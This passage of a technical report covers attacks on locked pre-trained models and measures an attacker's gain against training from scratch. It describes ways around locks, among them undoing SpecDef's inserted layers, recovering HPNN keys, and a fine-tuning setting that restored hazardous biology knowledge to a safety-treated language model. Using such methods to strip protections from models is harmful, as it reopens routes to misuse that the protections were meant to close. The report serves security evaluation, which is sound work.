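# Attacks on locked pre-trained models, and how the attacker's labelled data changes what they gain

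## What a locked model is, and what an attacker stands to gain from it

A locked model is a neural network that its owner has altered so that people without permission get little use out of it. Some owners do this to protect an expensive product against theft, and others do it so they can publish a model without also handing out a tool for harmful uses such as weapons development. An attacker may still get a copy of the locked model, and the obvious next step is to try to repair it with further training.

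That training usually takes labelled data, such as photographs marked with the right answer. The more the attacker has, the better the repaired model tends to get. But an attacker with a lot of labelled data could also have trained a good model without the stolen one. High accuracy after an attack is therefore weak evidence that the lock failed. A better test is whether the repaired model outperforms one the attacker could have trained from scratch on the same data.

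### Encoders, heads and three ways to train

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a set of examples. A pre-trained model is one that its developer has already trained on a very large dataset and that other people reuse for their own tasks. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision model from Meta with 7 billion weights, which learned from images without labels and serves many tasks without changes to its weights.

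People who reuse such a model usually treat it as two parts. The encoder (or feature extractor) turns an input into a list of numbers, and the head, usually a small classifier, turns that list into an answer. Almost all the weights are in the encoder. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) ran chest X-rays through the largest DINOv3 encoder, got 4,096 numbers for each image, and trained only a head on top. That head had about 2.1 million weights, roughly 0.03% as many as the encoder.

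The whole model is f(x) = v · g_B(x), where x is the input, g_B is the encoder with weights B, and v is the head. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) uses this notation for the two common ways of adapting a pre-trained model. Probing trains a new v and keeps B frozen. Full fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained B and trains B and v together. *DinoDental* (2026), a benchmark on dental images, includes a mixture of the two called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps B frozen and trains small extra matrices inside the encoder's layers. The remaining option is training from scratch, which starts the same kind of network from random weights instead of the pre-trained ones and uses only the attacker's data.

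Kumar and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same error on the same data, and differ only in their starting weights. So anything an attacker gains by fine-tuning a stolen model instead of training from scratch comes from a better starting point. Sometimes that gain is very small. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 labelled training images, pre-training raises one well-known network's accuracy from 94% to 98%.

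Full fine-tuning is not always a stronger attack than probing. Kumar and colleagues compared the two over ten benchmarks. When the test images resembled the training images, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and probing 83%. When they did not, fine-tuning averaged 59% and probing 66%. Fine-tuning had changed the encoder's features for images like those in the training set but left its features for other images largely unchanged. Probing first and then fine-tuning did better than either method alone. An attacker can try all three methods, so anyone testing a lock should try them too.

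### Three kinds of lock

A key lock makes the model work properly only for someone who holds a secret. Early schemes encrypted the weights or tied them to the hardware fingerprint of one device. In a more recent scheme, from *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the secret is a small patch of pixels in the corner of the image. The owner edits the weights to add a "disruptor", which corrupts the model's output for any image without the patch, and a detector neuron, which switches the disruptor off when the patch is present.

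A domain lock keeps the model useful on approved kinds of data and makes it fail on prohibited kinds, without needing a key. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) argued for this approach in *Non-Transferable Learning* because a key controls only who may use a model, and an authorised user can apply it to any kind of data. One of their examples is a recommendation system that a company trains on data from adults and wants to be useless for teenagers. In this literature, the source domain is the kind of data the model was made for, and the target domain is the kind the attacker wants to use it on.

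An adaptation lock leaves the released model working for everyone but makes fine-tuning slow, costly or unstable. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains how this is possible in terms of curvature, meaning how sharply the slope of the error changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, training must take small steps or it overshoots. For a well-behaved (convex) problem, the best possible method that uses only slopes is guaranteed to reach the attacker's tolerated error ε in about √(2LD²/ε) steps, where L is the curvature constant and D is the distance from the starting weights to good ones. Multiplying L by a hundred therefore raises that figure tenfold.

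Their algorithm, SpecDef, raises L without changing the model's outputs. It multiplies a weight matrix's largest singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs) by a large number, then adds a layer next to the matrix that reverses the scaling. The owner does this once before release, which takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of the 20-billion-weight language model GPT-OSS-20b.

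The categories can overlap. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) describes what amounts to an adaptation lock with a key. The owner of a language model keeps a private mask, a record of which weights to update. The released model works for anyone, but only people who have the mask can fine-tune it well.

Papers use "lock" in two senses. *ModelLock* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses "model lock" for a key lock, and the survey *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (2024) lists an earlier key-based scheme called M-LOCK. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues) uses "locks" for making training fail on any downstream task. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) follows that usage and credits the term to the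 spectral-deformation paper. Readers therefore can't tell from "model locking" in a title which sense is meant. A key-locked model is supposed to be useless without the key, while an adaptation-locked one is supposed to work perfectly well until somebody tries to change it.

### What the attacker has and knows

Security researchers state their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that a threat model should cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and that without one a claim of security is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The paper is about adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), but the scheme also applies to locks.

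The attacker wants the model to perform some task accurately. With a key lock, this is often the task the owner built the model for, as Gao and colleagues assume, while with a domain lock it is the prohibited task.

Attackers have two main levels of access. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can send images to the encoder and get back lists of numbers, but can't reach the encoder itself, perhaps because it runs on a company's servers. Such an attacker can probe but can't fine-tune. An attacker with the weights can do both, and can also delete layers, rescale matrices or search for the key. A lock that holds against the outputs-only attacker may be worth having for a paid service, but the owner can infer very little from that about what would happen if the weights leaked.

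The standard assumption about what an attacker knows dates from 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on keeping the system secret, and should do no harm if it fell into enemy hands. The idea, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For locked models, this means an attacker who has read the paper, knows the algorithm, and lacks only the owner's secret, such as the patch, the mask or the random numbers. Sakamoto and colleagues adopt exactly this assumption. Other work assumes the attacker knows less. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) presents a key lock that hides a chosen subset of the weights, but its analysis excludes attackers who exploit knowledge of how the owner chose that subset, even though Kerckhoffs's principle covers them.

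Carlini and colleagues add two conditions on the secret itself. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Model locks have trouble with both. When the owner trains the key into the weights, every new key requires another training run. Sutton and colleagues avoid this by editing the weights directly, so each customer can get a different lock. But a new key protects only copies released after the change, because nobody can recall weights already in circulation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defining feature of open release. An attacker with the weights can also search for a working key the way one trains a network, by adjusting a candidate until the accuracy rises. *Authority Backdoor* (2025), which ties a model to a trigger held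 in hardware, includes this kind of attacker in its tests.

The attacker's resources include a label budget, n, which is the number of labelled examples they hold for the task they care about. Ding and colleagues give their attacker a small share of the target data, for example 10%. The same percentage can describe very different attackers, since 10% of a 60,000-image dataset is 6,000 labels and 10% of a 5,000-image dataset is 500.

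The attacker's other resource is compute. Sakamoto and colleagues assume the attacker has far less than it would take to pre-train an equivalent model or to distill one, meaning to train a new model to imitate the locked model's outputs. They concede that no lock can withstand an attacker with enough compute for either. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* excludes the same attackers. This assumption is reasonable for large language models, since few attackers have the compute to pre-train one. It is much less reasonable for small image classifiers. Training one from scratch takes little compute, and the attacker is usually short of labels instead, so that option can't be ruled out.

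### Why the attacker must know about the lock

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against any other kind of attack "of very limited utility".

They had reason to be strict, because many earlier defences against adversarial examples had failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts this history in its appendix. Early on, two researchers evaded ten out of ten proposed methods for detecting such inputs. Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, seven turned out to rely on the same weakness, and all seven were broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues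 (2020) then broke thirteen more, although the people who proposed them had already tried adaptive attacks. No single technique worked on all thirteen, and each attack had to be tuned to its particular defence.

The weakness behind the seven failures shows how a bad test can make a defence look strong. Most attacks follow gradients, the slopes that indicate which small change to an input would do the most damage. A defence can scramble the gradients without removing the damaging inputs. A standard attack then fails, but one that estimates the gradients another way can still find them.

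Whether a lock appears to work can also depend on a single setting in the attack. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tried to restore dangerous biology knowledge to language models given various protective treatments, and measured the result with a multiple-choice test. The model given one treatment, called TAR, scored 29% before fine-tuning. At a learning rate (the size of each training step) of one millionth, 510 steps of fine-tuning raised the score only to 31%. At ten times that rate, about 66 steps raised it to 64%, so an evaluator who tried only the lower rate would have reported that the treatment worked.

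SpecDef works well against an attacker who fine-tunes in the ordinary way. However, its inventors prove that an attacker with sufficient knowledge can restore fast training, against SpecDef and a broad class of similar methods, by enlarging the model in proportion to its original size. Simple cases are even easier to attack, because two consecutive linear layers multiply out to one. An attacker who knows that the owner inserted a compensating layer can multiply it into its neighbour and recover the original matrix. Sakamoto and colleagues make the same point about inserted pairs of matrices in general.

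The accuracy measured after an attack is a lower bound on what an attacker can get from the locked model. An experiment reports only the best result that someone found, and a cleverer attacker may find a better one.

### The attacker's gain

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging openly released models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that of technologies people already have. Tse and colleagues also use marginal risk, weighing it against the benefits of openness. This report's central comparison applies the same idea to a single locked model and a single attacker. The attacker's gain is what they can achieve with the model minus what they could achieve without it.

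Let A_locked(n) be the best accuracy the attacker can reach starting from the locked model with n labelled examples. Let A_outside(n) be the outside option: the best accuracy they could reach with the same n examples and no locked model, whether from scratch or from some public model. The attacker's gain is

G(n) = A_locked(n) − A_outside(n).

The owner may care about another quantity, the loss that the lock inflicts. If A_unlocked(n) is what the attacker would have reached from the same model without the lock, that loss is

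L(n) = A_unlocked(n) − A_locked(n).

This L is unrelated to the curvature constant above. The numbers in the following example are invented, and the outside option is training from scratch.

| Labels, n | From scratch | Locked model | Unlocked model | Gain, G(n) | Loss, L(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 45% | 80% | +15 points | 35 points |
| 10,000 | 90% | 88% | 93% | −2 points | 5 points |

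The attacker with 100 labels gains more from the locked model than the attacker with 10,000, although the first reaches only 45% with it and the second reaches 88%. The locked column alone is therefore misleading, because it makes the lock look effective only against the attacker with fewer labels. With 100 labels, the locked model scores 35 points below the original but still 15 points above anything the attacker could have built alone. With 10,000 labels, the attacker would have done better to train from scratch. The gain is negative in this case, which means that the locked weights are a worse starting point than random ones. A sensible attacker would ignore them, so in practice the gain is zero.

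Neither quantity can stand in for the other. Adding them gives

G(n) + L(n) = A_unlocked(n) − A_outside(n),

which is simply what the unlocked model would have been worth to this attacker. In the example that is 50 points at 100 labels and 3 points at 10,000. The lock decides how those points split between what the attacker keeps and what the attacker loses. At 10,000 labels there was hardly anything to protect in the first place, and a small L(n) there is no great mark against the lock.

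Accuracy doesn't measure the compute an attacker needs, which is most of what an adaptation lock is meant to change. For adaptation locks, Sakamoto and colleagues compare the GPU-hours needed to reach a given performance with and without the lock. The outside option also needs careful measurement, because a badly tuned run from scratch makes the attacker's gain look larger than it is.

Ignoring public models can overstate what an attacker gains from a locked one. Gao and colleagues lock only models that their owners have fine-tuned on private data, because so many large pre-trained models are free to download. Suppose a free encoder would take the attacker with 100 labels to 70%. The same lock still leaves them 35 points below the unlocked model, but G(100) drops from +15 to −25, so they have no reason to use the locked model.

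## How much labelled data pre-training is worth when nothing is locked

A lock can take away only the accuracy that pre-training adds. Researchers measure this gain by comparing two learning curves, which plot accuracy against the label budget n, one for fine-tuning an unlocked pre-trained model and one for training the same network from scratch. If training from scratch is the attacker's outside option, the height of the first curve above the second is A_unlocked(n) − A_outside(n). This is the total that a lock splits between what the attacker keeps and what the attacker loses, so a lock has no accuracy to protect where the curves meet.

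### Two learning curves

*Machine Learning for Charge State Characterization of Isolated Double Quantum Dots* (2026) has unusually clear curves showing how accuracy changes with the amount of labelled data, with and without pre-training. The network reads measurements of quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons. The researchers pre-trained it on simulated measurements, fine-tuned it on real ones labelled by hand, and scored how often its count was exactly right. With 5% of the labels, the fine-tuned network scored 90.9% and one trained from scratch scored 32.1%. With all the labels, the scores were 95.3% and 96.4%. The benefit of pre-training therefore fell from about 59 points to about minus one. A test at a single n can miss this change, which is why one later scheme scores a lock by the area under its whole curve.

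With much larger label budgets, too, the gain from pre-training shrinks as labels are added. *Selfie* (2019) introduced a way to pre-train on unlabelled images and tested it on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. Pre-training added 1.4 points of accuracy with 20% of the labels and 0.1 points with all of them.

The usual explanation is overfitting. A network that starts from random weights has to learn even basic features, such as edges and textures, from its n examples. When n is small, many settings of the weights fit the examples, but most of them do badly on new images. A pre-trained encoder already has the basic features, so it needs the labels only to learn how to use them. As n grows, the from-scratch network can learn the same features from the examples, and pre-training helps less. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) reaches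 this result in a mathematical model of very wide networks, where features from the source task are crucial when target data is scarce and add little when it is plentiful.

Another possible explanation is that pre-training helps the training procedure find better solutions that it would never reach from random weights. In that case the advantage should persist at large n. Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, tested this with four pre-training methods on four tasks, using computer-generated images so that they could have as many labels as they liked. The advantage was large with few labels but shrank towards zero as labels were added, usually before accuracy had stopped rising. They concluded that pre-training mainly reduces overfitting. Pre-training also helped a large network more than a small one, since the large one overfits more when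 it starts from random weights.

How soon the pre-trained curve levels off depends partly on whether the encoder can change. *Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development* (2026) gives a bound for probing, in which the number of labels needed grows with the number of features the encoder supplies (64 in that case), not with the size of the raw input. The bound also has a term for whatever the encoder fails to represent, which full fine-tuning can reduce but extra labels for the head can't. *Learning Transferable Predictability Representations* (2026) compared frozen and fully fine-tuned encoders on data from physical systems such as a driven pendulum, using 5 to 100 labelled examples. On its main measure, a frozen encoder gave little of the benefit of full fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was still ahead of the from-scratch one at 100 examples, so their curves may meet only beyond the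 range tested.

A simple formula shows when they meet. Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, studied networks that predict which drugs act on which proteins, and one of the curves they fitted was

A(n) = c − e^(b − a·n).

Here c is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, a is how fast each label helps, and b sets the starting point. They treat data from other tasks as a further subtraction in the exponent, as if the network had already seen some examples. Call that head start m, and let c′ be the ceiling of the pre-trained model. The advantage of pre-training is then

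e^(b − a·n) · (1 − e^(−m)) − (c − c′).

The first part shrinks by a constant factor with each added label. If the two ceilings are equal, the curves converge and never cross. If pre-training lowers the ceiling even slightly, they must cross, because the first part eventually falls below c − c′. Real curves are less regular, but both patterns appear in experiments.

### Object detection in 2018

In 2018 almost everyone who built an object detector began with an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, asked whether this was necessary. They trained Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects, on COCO, a set of 118,000 photographs with about seven labelled objects in each. One copy started from ImageNet weights and the other from random ones. They kept the standard architecture and its usual settings, which suited fine-tuning,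 except that they trained for longer and used normalisation layers that work without pre-training. Normalisation layers keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range.

The from-scratch model caught up with the pre-trained one only after longer training. Both were scored on average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds the right objects and places boxes around them accurately. After 180,000 training steps the from-scratch model scored 36.8 and the pre-trained one 40.3. After 540,000 steps they scored 41.3 and 41.1, so the 3.5-point advantage from pre-training had disappeared. He et al. argue that the long schedule is the fair one, since the pre-trained model had already been through more than a million ImageNet images a hundred times.

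They then cut down the training set. For the last three rows below, they tuned the settings for the pre-trained model and reused them for the other model, which if anything favours pre-training. The settings in the 35,000-image row also favour pre-training, if anything.

| COCO training images | Pre-trained (AP) | From scratch (AP) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 | −0.2 |
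| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 | +0.1 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 | +6.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 | +6.4 |

With 10,000 images, training from scratch matched pre-training, but it took 220,000 steps compared with 60,000 for the pre-trained model. With 3,500 images, it didn't catch up. With 1,000, the from-scratch model fitted its training images as well as the pre-trained model did but performed much worse on new ones, a sign of overfitting. Tuning the settings for the from-scratch model raised its score to 5.4, still far below the pre-trained model's.

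When the number of labelled images drops from 3,500 to 1,000, the accuracy gap between the two models doesn't grow in points, because both are poor by then, but the ratio of their accuracies rises from 1.7 to 2.8. The claim that pre-training matters most when labels are few is therefore safer for ratios, or for labels saved, than for points of accuracy.

He and colleagues found one apparent exception. On PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset, training from scratch reached 77.6, compared with 82.7 with pre-training, and never caught up, even though there were 15,000 training images. They suspected this was because the images averaged only 2.3 labelled objects each, in 20 categories instead of COCO's 80. The object counts support this. VOC has about 35,000 labelled objects, which puts it between the COCO subset where training from scratch failed (3,500 images, about 25,000 objects) and the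 one where it succeeded (10,000 images, about 70,000 objects). Whether an attacker has a lot of labelled data can therefore depend on whether one counts images or objects.

These results don't give a universal threshold, because the encoder came from 2018 and had learned from about a million images. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks on 12 datasets and found a correlation of 0.96 between ImageNet accuracy and performance after fine-tuning. An attacker starting from a strong modern encoder would probably keep an advantage well past 10,000 images.

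Training from scratch also gives noisy results when labels are scarce. In a classroom example with 30 training images, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports average accuracy over eight runs of 63.6% from scratch, 69.5% for probing and 76.7% for fine-tuning. The standard deviation was 6.8 points from scratch and 1.2 for fine-tuning. A single low-scoring run from scratch could therefore make a stolen model look much more valuable than it is.

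### Pre-training counted as extra data

Gains in accuracy are hard to compare between tasks, so some researchers measure how many labels pre-training saves. Newell and Deng define the utility of pre-training as U(n) = n̂/n − 1, where n̂ is the number of labels a from-scratch model needs to match the accuracy of the pre-trained model with n labels. If 100 labels with pre-training do as well as 500 without, U(100) is 4. U(n) can't be calculated when the pre-trained model beats every from-scratch run, because n̂ is then unknown.

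Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, applied the same idea to language models at OpenAI. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights and some from weights pre-trained on English text. Suppose a pre-trained model fine-tuned on D_F characters of Python reaches a certain loss (its average prediction error). Let D_E be the number of characters that a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would need to reach that loss. The effective data transferred is the difference:

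D_T = D_E − D_F.

They measured this for many model sizes and datasets and looked for a pattern. The fraction D_T/(D_F + D_T) fitted the curve 1/(1 + (N*/N)^0.38), where N is the number of weights in the model, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position, and N* depends only on D_F. Rearranging gives D_T = D_F · (N/N*)^0.38. They then found that a power law described how N* varies with D_F, and putting that in gives

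D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β.

For transfer from English text to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. The constant k sets the overall scale, while the exponents describe how fast D_T grows with model size (β) and with the amount of fine-tuning data, D_F (α). Since α is well below 1, D_T grows far more slowly than D_F.

For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, N^β is about 774 and D_F^α is about 9.7, so D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters. The multiplier (D_F + D_T)/D_F is how many times larger pre-training effectively makes the fine-tuning set.

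| Python used for fine-tuning, D_F | Effective data transferred, D_T | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 142 million | 476 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 73 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 12 |

A hundred times more data makes D_T only 2.3 times larger, so the multiplier falls sharply. (Newell and Deng's utility is this multiplier minus one.) The figures are rough. For the first row, Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 directly off their measured curves, twice what the fitted formula gives.

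The formula holds only when data is scarce, which here means at most a tenth of D(N), the amount of Python a model of size N needs to reach 99% of the performance it would reach with unlimited data. Beyond that range, the measured points stop following the line. The formula therefore applies to the last row of the table only if a model with 40 million weights has a D(N) of at least 300 million characters. It also can't describe cases where pre-training hurts, because k, D_F and N are all positive, so D_T can't be negative.

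Hernandez and colleagues tested one target (Python) and one type of network, with no labelled data, and they say they don't know whether a supervised task would behave the same way. With labelled images, the multiplier still seems likely to fall as data grows, given the image results above, but the constants probably won't carry over. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) uses the same unit, effective data, to compare ways of fine-tuning a language model on 4 million tokens (word fragments), while *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models the loss directly, over several kinds of text.

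*Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) complicates the idea that pre-training is simply extra data. It fits a law for image tasks with between 1,000 and a million examples, in which the error is a sum of separate terms for the amount of pre-training data, the model size and the amount of fine-tuning data. Doubling the pre-training data therefore cuts the error by the same amount however many labels there are. But the law can't give the error curve for training from scratch, because its pre-training term grows without limit as pre-training data goes to zero.

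*Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (2026) tested models that classify particle jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, using pre-training sets that ranged from 100,000 jets to 100 million. Most of the seven pre-training methods gained essentially nothing from the extra pre-training data when the models were fine-tuned on 10,000 labelled jets, but nearly all of them gained when the full labelled set was used.

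This is consistent with Hernandez and colleagues, who compared pre-training with none, whereas the jet experiment compared more pre-training with less. The jet result means that more pre-training doesn't automatically make a model more useful to an attacker with few labels.

### When pre-training hurts

With enough fine-tuning data, pre-training can make the final model worse. Hernandez and colleagues saw this in their smallest models, which had about a million weights. On datasets of more than 100 million characters, these models did better when trained from scratch than when pre-trained on text first. Small pre-trained models failed to reach from-scratch performance even with 10 or 100 times D(N). They call this ossification, meaning that pre-training leaves the weights in a state from which they adapt badly. But they hadn't tuned their training settings for fine-tuning, and they thought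 better tuning might fix the problem. They also didn't know whether large models would behave the same way.

Some evidence on larger models comes from *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 2 billion weights on single languages, starting from either random weights or a model pre-trained on many languages. The pre-trained start was better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. So the crossing isn't limited to tiny models, although an attacker with that much text and compute would have little need to steal a model of this size. Data and compute also grew together in this comparison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of data. Longpre and colleagues leave the cause open.

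Too much pre-training can also make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at this than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. Their explanation is that longer pre-training makes the weights more sensitive. When they added random noise of a fixed size to small test models, the ones with more pre-training lost more of what they had learned.

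The effect didn't appear in the 7-billion-weight version at up to 3 trillion tokens. The comparison is between two pre-trained models, so it isn't evidence that training from scratch would have done better. It adds to the 2021 account by showing that poor adaptation doesn't require a huge fine-tuning set.

### Similar and dissimilar sources

Researchers call it negative transfer when learning from a source makes a model worse at its target. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, made this precise. Let A be a learning method, S the source data, T the target data and R the expected error on the target. Negative transfer occurs when

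R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)),

that is, when the method does worse with the source data than without it. They insist on the same method on both sides, because otherwise the difference might only show that one method is better than the other.

The attacker's gain is a different comparison, because the outside option can be any method or public model.

Wang and colleagues trace negative transfer to differences between source and target, but they argue that the amount of labelled target data also matters, and that more of it can make negative transfer either more or less likely. With no labels, a model trained on the target alone performs at chance, so transfer can hardly do worse. With plenty of labels, the target-only model is good, so even a slightly mismatched source can do damage. But more labels also help a good method work out which parts of the source are relevant.

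In the learning-curve formula, a similar source gives a larger head start m and a smaller loss of ceiling, c − c′. Both move the crossing to a larger n. Hernandez and colleagues' second set of constants shows the larger head start. When half of the pre-training data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. For the same model with 40 million weights, the three multipliers become about 1,800, 230 and 29, between two and four times the values for plain English.

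When pre-training suits the new task poorly, training from scratch catches up with fine-tuning on less labelled data. Kornblith and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but on two datasets the margin was tiny. Their best network distinguished car models with 93.3% accuracy after fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch, and aircraft models with 89.0% and 88.8%, even though these datasets had only 8,144 and 6,667 training images. ImageNet features seem to help little in telling one aircraft from another. Similarly, in object detection, He and colleagues found that training from scratch won by about a point when they counted only very accurately placed boxes, presumably because ImageNet labels name an object without giving its position.

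Similarity can be hard to judge in advance. Longpre and colleagues estimated, for 1,444 ordered pairs of languages, how much training on one helps or hinders the other. Pairs that shared a script interfered less, with an average score of −0.23 against −0.39 for pairs that did not, where zero means no transfer. But knowing that one language helped a second was almost no use in predicting whether the second helped the first. For image tasks with very few examples, *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) found that pre-training helped whether or not the source images were of the same kind as the target, though by different amounts. Transfer from a poorly matched source became less reliable as the number of target classes rose.

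A bad enough source model can hurt at small n too. *Multifaceted Analysis of Fine-Tuning in Deep Model for Visual Recognition* (2019) fine-tuned networks pre-trained on different numbers of categories. The network pre-trained on only 80 categories did worse than one trained from scratch. The researchers attributed this to its poor features and to the small learning rate normally used for fine-tuning, which an attacker could raise.

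*Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) proves a version of this for a much simpler kind of model. When there are more examples than unknowns, the method can reduce a poor pre-trained model's influence towards zero, and the harm disappears. When there are fewer, the examples leave part of the answer undetermined, and the pre-trained model determines that part however little weight it has. Dropping the pre-trained model entirely can then give a better result. This is encouraging for lock designers because a bad enough starting point can hurt attackers who have too few labels to correct it.

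## Locks that withhold a hardware key or some of the weights

The most direct way to give a thief a bad starting point is to withhold part of the model. The owner can withhold a key that the published weights need to compute correctly, or some of the weights themselves. Neither method changes the input, unlike Sutton and colleagues' lock, which opens when a patch of pixels is added to the image.

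### HPNN: a key that flips signs

*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposed a lock called Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN). The owner trains a network around a secret key and puts the weights on a public model-sharing site. Authorised users have a chip that contains the key and lets them use it without reading it. Anyone else can download the weights, but without the key the model's accuracy drops by 73 to 80 percentage points.

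An ordinary neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x + b, and passes it through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. HPNN puts a possible sign flip before the ReLU. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, write the result as

z = (−1)^K · (w·x + b),

where K is the neuron's key bit, either 0 or 1. Take a neuron with weights w = (−1, −2) and b = 1, whose right key bit is 1.

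| Input x | w·x + b | Output with K = 1 (right) | Output with K = 0 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With the wrong bit, the neuron outputs 0 where the next layer needs a 3, and 2 where it needs a 0.

The owner chooses the key before training and keeps it fixed. The flip is part of the network during training, so the errors pass back through it and every update to w and b is multiplied by the same factor, (−1)^K. Training therefore produces weights that suit that key. If the bit had been 0, the same neuron would have needed w = (1, 2) and b = −1.

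*Preventing AI Misuse*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the lock uses a sign flip because it is fast. A chip can flip a sign with one XOR operation, in the same cycle in which it computes the weighted sum. Each of the multiply-accumulate units that compute these sums has one key bit, which applies to every neuron the unit handles. The key can therefore have under a thousand bits even when the network has millions of neurons.

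### Fine-tuning HPNN with a tenth of the data

*Deep-Lock* (Alam, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2020), which describes a rival lock, cites the HPNN paper for the result that a thief with 10% of the training data can fine-tune an HPNN-locked model to 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images, which are small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes, so the thief has 6,000 labelled images for Fashion-MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10.

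Chakraborty and colleagues described HPNN as robust against fine-tuning, although these figures make it look broken. The difference is probably because they compared fine-tuning with what an attacker could achieve without the locked weights. According to *Preventing AI Misuse*, they got better accuracy by training from random weights than by fine-tuning the locked ones. Li and colleagues cite them as also finding that fine-tuning from a random wrong key took more computing than training from scratch. If the accuracy comparison holds at the 10% share, the attacker gains no accuracy from the locked weights there, and the 78.53% is due to the 5,000 labels. The review nevertheless counts the ease of fine-tuning as a flaw in HPNN, which it appears to be if one considers only the accuracy after the attack.

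Both accounts of the comparison are second-hand, and neither includes the accuracy of a model trained from scratch. An attacker with 100 or 500 labels is also a harder test for the lock, because training from scratch works poorly with so few labels.

HPNN's weights could plausibly help such a thief, because a sign flip doesn't change the ratios between a neuron's weights, which determine what pattern it detects. Li and colleagues prove that the boundary where a neuron's weighted sum is zero doesn't depend on that neuron's own key bit, so a wrong bit only swaps the side on which the neuron is active. In the first layer of an image classifier, for example, a neuron meant to respond to a light-to-dark edge would respond to a dark-to-light one, and a later layer could learn to use that. The damage is worse in deeper layers, because wrong bits in one layer change the inputs to the next. But a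 random guess gets about half the bits right, and a thief who knows the design could freeze the weights and use the labels to fit only the key, which means estimating perhaps a few hundred signs instead of millions of weights.

Earlier approximate attacks, including one that used a genetic algorithm (which combines good guesses to produce better ones), reached only low accuracy. Li and colleagues found a way to recover the key exactly.

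### Recovering the key without any labels

Their attacker has the published weights and a working device, such as one a customer bought legally. The attacker can't read the key, but can run any input through the device and see the output. The attack needs no training data, so n = 0.

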